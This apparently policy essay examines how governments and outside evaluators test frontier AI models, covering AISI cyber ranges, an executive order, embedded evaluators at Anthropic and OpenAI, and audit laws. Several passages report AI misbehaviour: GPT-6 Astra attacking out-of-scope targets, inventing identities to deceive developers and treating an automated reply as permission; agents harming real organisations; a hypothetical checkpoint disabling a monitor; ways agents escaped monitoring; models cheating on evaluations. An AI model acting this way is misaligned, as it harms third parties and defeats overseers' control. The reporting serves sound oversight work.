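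These tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

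Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones". The first completion of "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress. The April result therefore understated the capability of the newer checkpoint, which had the same model name.

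OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI gives the same test to rival companies' models, which allows comparisons that are hard to make from the companies' system cards.

Both networks were easy targets. AISI told the models to attack and gave them initial access. The networks had no defenders or defensive tools, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

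The scores also depend on how much computing AISI lets a model use. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so its score may understate its ability. Cheating may have the opposite effect, because a model that finds a shortcut may finish a task without the skill the task was meant to measure. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

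### GPT-6 Astra and targets outside the test

AISI investigated whether Astra would attack systems that nobody had told it to attack. It put a pre-release version in a simulated security test and switched off the cyber classifiers. The simulation included open-source projects outside the scope of the test.

Astra completed a supply chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

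Vague instructions might have explained this, so AISI rewrote them to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

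The 29.2% describes Astra's behaviour without the classifiers, not how often it would do this to a customer. This is useful to know because classifiers can fail. OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* treats unauthorised action by the model as one of two routes to severe cyber harm, alongside misuse by attackers.

AISI's results are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's own. In OpenAI's test with barriers, Astra looked for a way around them far less often than Sol did. AISI ranked the two models in the reverse order, a difference that OpenAI's figures alone would not have shown. Part of the reason may be that Astra is better at hacking, since a less skilled model might try an attack and fail to complete it. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often. The most likely explanation is that the tests put the models in different situations, and that a model that respects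 a locked file may not respect the boundaries of a hacking exercise.

According to AISI, the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have recognised the simulation, which could have made it behave better or worse. After reading the transcripts and comparing them with earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that it was "possible" Astra would attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

### Making the tests more realistic

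AISI later built "Zero Energy", a network with some of the defences that "The Last Ones" lacked. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, and its computers have automated protection. AISI did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design. AISI gave the models a single goal, to gain administrative control of the research systems.

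Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run on the range. Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*, AISI had planned to use the range for several months, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the models had beaten it the first time AISI tried them.

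These results, published on 1 December, partly answer the question AISI left open in April, but they don't show that the models could break into a well-run company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

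Other omissions make the result understate what a model could do. AISI did not test models with a human expert steering them or with a larger budget.

Connecting a test to the real internet makes it more realistic but can be dangerous, as AISI learned during a cyber evaluation in mid-2026. It told AI agents to break into three connected simulated networks, gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and disabled cyber classifiers. The agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. OpenAI counts 19 events, two involving Sol and the rest involving models from another developer. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply chain attack.

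The incident gives some support to the concern about Astra, because a different company's model had done something similar on the real internet. It also shows that a government tester can cause the harm it is testing for. AISI has since changed its evaluation security, but said in October that work remained.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on cybersecurity and advanced AI. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for testing models.

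The benchmark covers only advanced cyber capabilities. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop it and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. The order does not mention CAISI, although the officials must consult NIST's director, among others.

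Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to the model and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Trump's AI order gives the government access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", so the public launch may come later. Press accounts differ on when this access ends. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes it as access for up to 30 days before developers release the models "more broadly", which readers could take to mean the public launch.

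If the developer of Wren, the invented chatbot, gives the government access on 1 March and uses the full 30 days, its partners get Wren on 31 March. The order sets no date for a public launch and doesn't require one. It also sets no minimum period for government access, so a developer could offer three days and stay within the 30-day limit.

The order requires protections for the developer's secrets, including limits on what the government may disclose. It sets no pass mark and gives officials no right to delay a release. If the NSA finds on day 29 that Wren can break into power stations, Wren's developer still decides whether to release it.

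A separate clause states that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. The clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export control law to demand a licence for Fable 5.

### The framework since August

The 60 days ended on 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start. As background, Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that AI agents had broken into several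 companies weeks before the announcement.

The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing which developers take part, or whether the NSA examined Astra, which OpenAI released a month after the announcement. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, which is one of the few public signs that the order has changed a developer's practices.

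Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models on the tasks, and attackers could learn from them. But the White House could publish the framework's procedures, including how long reviews last and what happens after a bad result, without revealing any test questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

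The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points out that it builds lasting institutions. If Congress later wanted compulsory testing, it would already have a benchmark, a threshold and an agency in charge of both. Companies may also find it hard to refuse a request from a government that has recently forced a competitor to withdraw its model.

### Why a government might be the right tester

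Government testers can use intelligence about hostile states' methods and targets that agencies will not share with private evaluators. The NSA can build that knowledge into its benchmark, and AISI can ask the NCSC for similar help.

Governments can also keep test questions away from developers. CAISI worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the company had held the data back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they learn the test without gaining the general ability. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models mostly answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

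AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, a fee from the developer. They still depend on developers for access to models, but a law giving them a right of access would end that dependence.

### Why a government might be the wrong tester

Government testers answer to politicians. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre influence and money. The request alone does not show that anyone has changed a finding, but CAISI's silence makes that possibility harder to rule out.

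Political pressure in Britain has lately favoured disclosure. Prime Minister Andy Burnham saw the "Zero Energy" results before AISI published them, and he asked the institute to publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His government wants an international agreement on AI safety, so alarming results help its case. A government that wanted to attract AI companies might prefer the institute to publish less.

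CAISI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In April 2026 it hired a director and dismissed them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a high-assurance audit of one frontier developer would cost several million dollars a year, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for only a few.

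Both governments have small testing staffs that must choose what to test, and both put national security first. The American benchmark would not show whether Wren gives dangerous medical advice or ranks job applicants unfairly. AISI's research is broader and includes fraud, political persuasion and flattery by chatbots. I think putting security first is defensible, because private evaluators are least able to test for hazards that depend on secret information.

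The greatest weakness is that neither AISI nor CAISI can block a release. A House of Commons committee found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a regulator that can require independent checks of safety claims, delay or prohibit deployment, and pause dangerous training.

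This regulator would be separate from AISI. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Engineers may speak more freely to a tester who cannot punish them, but this advantage would shrink if AISI had to pass everything it learned to the regulator. The FDA manages without such a division, as its reviewers both examine the evidence and can refuse clearance.

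Burnham's government has so far asked companies to cooperate. At the end of November he offered them AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models and asked them to be transparent.

### Compulsory testing and large firms

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI wanted compulsory national regulation in the United States. The company had also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Mandatory testing would remove the unfair advantage that developers gain by skipping voluntary tests, which delay sales by weeks.

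One objection is that OpenAI would gain from rules that its smaller competitors could not afford to follow. A large developer already has security staff, lawyers and people who deal with government testers every month. A start-up with 30 employees might have to hire them. A 30-day delay costs a rich company some revenue, but it could use up much of a small company's remaining cash.

OpenAI's self-interest does not make the proposal wrong, and the cost depends on which models the law covers. If the government pays for the tests and examines only models above a high capability threshold, most start-ups will never have a model tested. The median run on "Zero Energy" cost $168, which suggests that running the tests can be cheap, although building that network surely cost far more.

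However, a fixed threshold that covered only the largest developers in January could cover much smaller ones by the summer. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Raising the threshold to keep pace would spare smaller developers the cost of testing, but it would also exempt models as dangerous as those that required testing six months earlier.

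## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Government testers usually see a model when it is nearly finished. By then the developer's staff may have used it for weeks to write code and run experiments on internal systems. A test of the final checkpoint reveals little about that period, or about what earlier checkpoints did during training. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from agents in one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

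Suppose a developer lets its chatbot maintain the company's training code for two months before launch. In the third week, a checkpoint of the model switches off a monitor that is slowing it down, and later training happens to remove this behavior. A red-teamer who receives only the final model would find nothing wrong. An evaluator inside the company could find the event in the monitoring records, ask the engineers why nobody noticed, and check what else that checkpoint did.

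Records of real use also help with a general weakness of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about behaviour outside the test. The monitoring records of Wren's two months at work come from real use rather than a test.

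For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whole companies at one point in time instead of single models before release. The participating developers gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. They also approved which of that information METR could disclose.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the promises but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

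### What METR found in earlier reviews

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low, in 2025. For that year's pilot report, METR received internal documents and written answers from Anthropic and interviewed key employees. It later reviewed the February 2026 report's section on AI that automates AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

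In these reviews METR relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic supplied, as is typical of the lowest AI Assurance Level. METR gathered more of its own evidence when it attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR (2026) reported several new vulnerabilities, some since patched, and concluded that none severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic received the full 26-page account and some METR staff received a redacted version, so the public has to trust METR's judgement of what counts as severe.

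METR and Redwood ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August and found several new ways for the company's agents to escape monitoring or security restrictions. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions. Each organisation sent one researcher, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public summary was broad, and the company could remove sensitive information from it. The evaluators could not independently disclose any removals. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

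On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He wrote that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his own. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In his view, publishing the causes of the speedup would have revealed commercial secrets and increased the risks by helping other developers go faster.

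McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but the missing passages are the evidence for the main finding. The report also doesn't prove METR's independence. Although Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a slowdown, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that it is speeding up.

McCandlish stressed that this work began well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it.

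### Anthropic's arrangement

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

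Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong reason. The six evaluators work separately from their METR colleagues, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, since METR is now working with OpenAI too. But it probably stops METR from comparing what its staff see at the two companies, which would be one of the main benefits of having the same evaluator at both.

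METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, although it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The top tier, which only METR has, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one.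 Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

Anthropic seems to have offered evaluators more generous terms as the negotiations went on. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this was not accurate for all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions. While new evaluators learned how its models operate, it kept the right to approve their reports. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve the full text of reports, and that it redacted confidential information as standard practice.

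A trial period for newcomers makes some sense, because an inexperienced evaluator could publish something that helps an attacker. But if SecureBio publishes a favourable review, readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

### OpenAI's arrangement

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

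Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reproduces much of the post, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes several of the restrictions. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
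| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the company's monitoring | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce, a research non-profit | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire, which studies the internals of models | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

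Apollo has the most detailed public terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

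A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that Wren's monitors were off for a weekend. Under Apollo's terms, the evaluator would need to find the gap in the logs or get the company to confirm it. If she could do neither, she could report only that the company had declined to confirm something. Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the company could not veto the finding, though it could still remove details in the agreed categories. OpenAI's rule guards against an evaluator publishing office gossip as fact, but outsiders can often learn about undocumented events only from staff.

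Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scheme falls well short of this. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

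OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

Both sides can be right. A few well-chosen records may be enough to test a specific claim, but an evaluator limited to a list of approved records and people is unlikely to discover a problem OpenAI has not thought of. Mowshowitz considers the four assessors good choices but thinks the scheme may satisfy OpenAI's promises under a White House accord without meeting Altman's pledge.

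### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

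The accord creates no legal duties, although its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass audits that have little in common.

On 3 December, the signatories agreed deadlines with Trump's AI task force. According to CNA (2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

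The order of these dates is a little odd, because a company could hire an auditor a month before it has the standards she is supposed to check. She could help by exposing gaps in the draft, but she would then be auditing rules she had helped to write. The agreed dates do not include one for publishing an audit.

OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring fits the accord's description of an external check quite well. Goodfire's work seems closer to giving OpenAI extra expertise than to checking its claims.

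### When the developer pays or controls access

The developers chose all of these evaluators and can decide not to invite them back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She is quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

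In the same article, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits with credit ratings, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the seller of a bond could in effect shop around for the grade it wanted. An agency that was too strict risked losing business to a more lenient one, even if nobody asked it to change a grade.

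The comparison is imperfect because most of these evaluators are non-profits, and some have other funding. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. This funding makes it easier for METR to risk offending a developer, but METR and the UK's AI Security Institute both still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe other sources of bias. Evaluators may own shares in a developer they used to work for, which they often cannot sell for some time. They may also hope for a job there later. Koivula and Tlaie write that research on financial auditing shows such incentives systematically bias findings towards what management wants.

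On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they set out five conditions:

- The evaluators are independent. They keep full editorial control, no frontier developer owns or governs them, they have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and no reward depends on what they find.
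- Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to time-limited redactions for a few purposes, and can speak to the board without a filter.
- Developers do not retaliate against them, and their funding can survive an unflattering report.
- Their access matches that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

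Anthropic's terms with METR nearly meet these conditions, except for the withheld architecture. OpenAI meets the demand for several organisations, but its approved lists and lack of Slack access do not meet the last condition. The letter also leaves a gap, because it forbids payment that depends on the findings but allows a developer to pay a flat fee and choose another evaluator the next year.

Many of the signatories stand to gain work from embedded evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members are not independent themselves. Wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. He applies a test from METR's own policy, namely whether a reasonable outsider who knew of every conflict would trust an assessment materially less. He thinks the answer would be obvious if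 the donors had made their money in oil or tobacco.

Bak-Coleman does not show that a donor has changed a finding, and he says his argument is about the structure, not individual intentions. A donor also cannot cut off an evaluator's access to a laboratory after a bad report. Still, if outside evaluators are meant to be more believable than the company, it is a serious problem when a reader learns that the same investors fund both.

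### Pooled funding, assigned auditors and cooling-off periods

Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool that funds the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Koivula and Tlaie describe a precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection. With a pool, a developer that disliked METR's report could not cut METR's pay. But it could still refuse METR access, and if all the money came from developers, they might collectively prefer a fund that hired lenient evaluators.

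If a regulator or the manager of the pool assigned an evaluator to each developer, the developer could not choose the one it preferred, and evaluators would have no reason to please it in the hope of an invitation. But the developer would have to show its secrets to people it had not picked, and would probably agree only if the law required it. Assignment also requires a good supply of qualified evaluators, because if only three organisations can examine a training run, the developer may know in advance who is coming.

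A cooling-off period would prevent people from moving straight between a developer and its evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the Forum's standard, AEF-1, does not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. In his invented example, the company an evaluator is examining offers him a job at four times his salary. A rule against joining that company for, say, two years would make the offer much less tempting. However, many people who understand frontier training learned about it at a frontier developer. Barring them only from reviewing their former employer would exclude fewer of them than barring them from all evaluation work.

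None of these remedies would make the others unnecessary, because pay, choice and future jobs can each influence an evaluator separately.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

In September, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that this work will include red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, and that the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity for it.

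Accenture also sells services based on Anthropic's products. The two companies had earlier announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and give tens of thousands of Accenture's developers access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's chief executive called the Claude Code rollout the company's largest deployment ever.

This looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the open letter rules out. It also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's own criteria, under which, Clubic reports, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. If Faculty found Claude unsafe for use in banks, the finding would hurt a product that other parts of Accenture are selling to banks. Arthur Andersen had the same kind of conflict of interest with Enron.

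Anthropic argues that Accenture understands how businesses and governments use AI and will bring that knowledge to its evaluations. METR may lack this advantage. The arrangement is not exclusive, so others can check the same models. Losing Anthropic's evaluation work would hardly threaten a company as large as Accenture, whereas a small non-profit might not survive losing its main source of access.

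Pooled funding would not help much, because the conflict comes from Accenture's other revenue and not from the evaluation fee. A cooling-off period for individual staff would not address it either. An independent body that assigned evaluators could pick a firm that does not sell Claude. Without such a body, Anthropic could use Accenture's expertise but have evaluators with less at stake judge its safety.

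### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson described as "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result.

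OpenAI disputed this. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them. It announced the contracts the following month.

These statements do not show what the employees shared or whether they broke a reasonable rule. The accounts may be compatible, because a message to an evaluator can also contain information that the employee had no permission to share. A company that trains dangerous models has good reasons to control who can send details about them outside the company.

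Whichever account of the dismissals is right, an employee who believes two colleagues lost their jobs for talking to evaluators may decide to say nothing. Pooled funding, assigned auditors, cooling-off periods and the open letter's protection against retaliation would not change that, because they all protect evaluators and not the staff they interview. A day before Anthropic announced its scheme, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, an employee outside the approved list cannot have such an interview without the company's knowledge. A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator, with protection for those who follow it, would address the problem more directly.

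### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares METR's six-person team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, so some things will go unreviewed and readers will not know which.

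The investigation of the Hugging Face incident gives his point some support. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A small team therefore can't yet make up for its size by having AI analyze the material.

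How much this matters depends on what the team is trying to show. One record of a model attacking its monitor would refute the claim that this never happened, but confirming it would take a search of all the records or a very large sample. Apollo's six people have 24 person-months for four claims, or about six per claim if they divide the time evenly. That could be plenty of time to find a serious flaw in OpenAI's argument, but a report that finds none would be weaker evidence.

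There is also a practical case for starting with a small team. METR and Redwood needed only two researchers and three weeks to find vulnerabilities that OpenAI then had to fix. A small team is less likely to leak secrets, and it can learn which records and meetings are useful before more people arrive. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so requiring 50 at each developer might delay the work. Krell himself would rather have the six evaluators than none, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

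Krell proposes to judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable. METR's November finding makes this more urgent, because if Anthropic is developing systems twice as fast as it was a year ago, a team that stays at six evaluators will examine a shrinking share of the work.

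## Audit laws in Illinois, California and New York

Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators into their offices voluntarily, and either company could stop. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California regulates the auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. New York requires developers to publish safety information but, according to lawyers who have compared the three states, does not require an audit.

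### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers.

The duty applies to a company that has trained a model, or started to, with more than 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Later training counts towards the FLOP total, so a model built with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then trained with another 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is over the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26.

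According to Mondaq, the Illinois law applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use, even if the company is based elsewhere. But the revenue condition excludes a laboratory that spends billions on training and sells very little.

### What the auditor has to find out

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. It does not require a licence, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The bill does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consultancy that sells the developer's products could do the audit.

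The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can prohibit copying or taking notes. The bill does not expressly provide for interviews with staff or access to the models.

The auditor's main task is to report whether the company has "substantially complied" with its safety duties. From 2028 these duties include writing, publishing and following a safety framework that covers ten subjects, such as how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects its unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. She also assesses the company's internal controls, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements.

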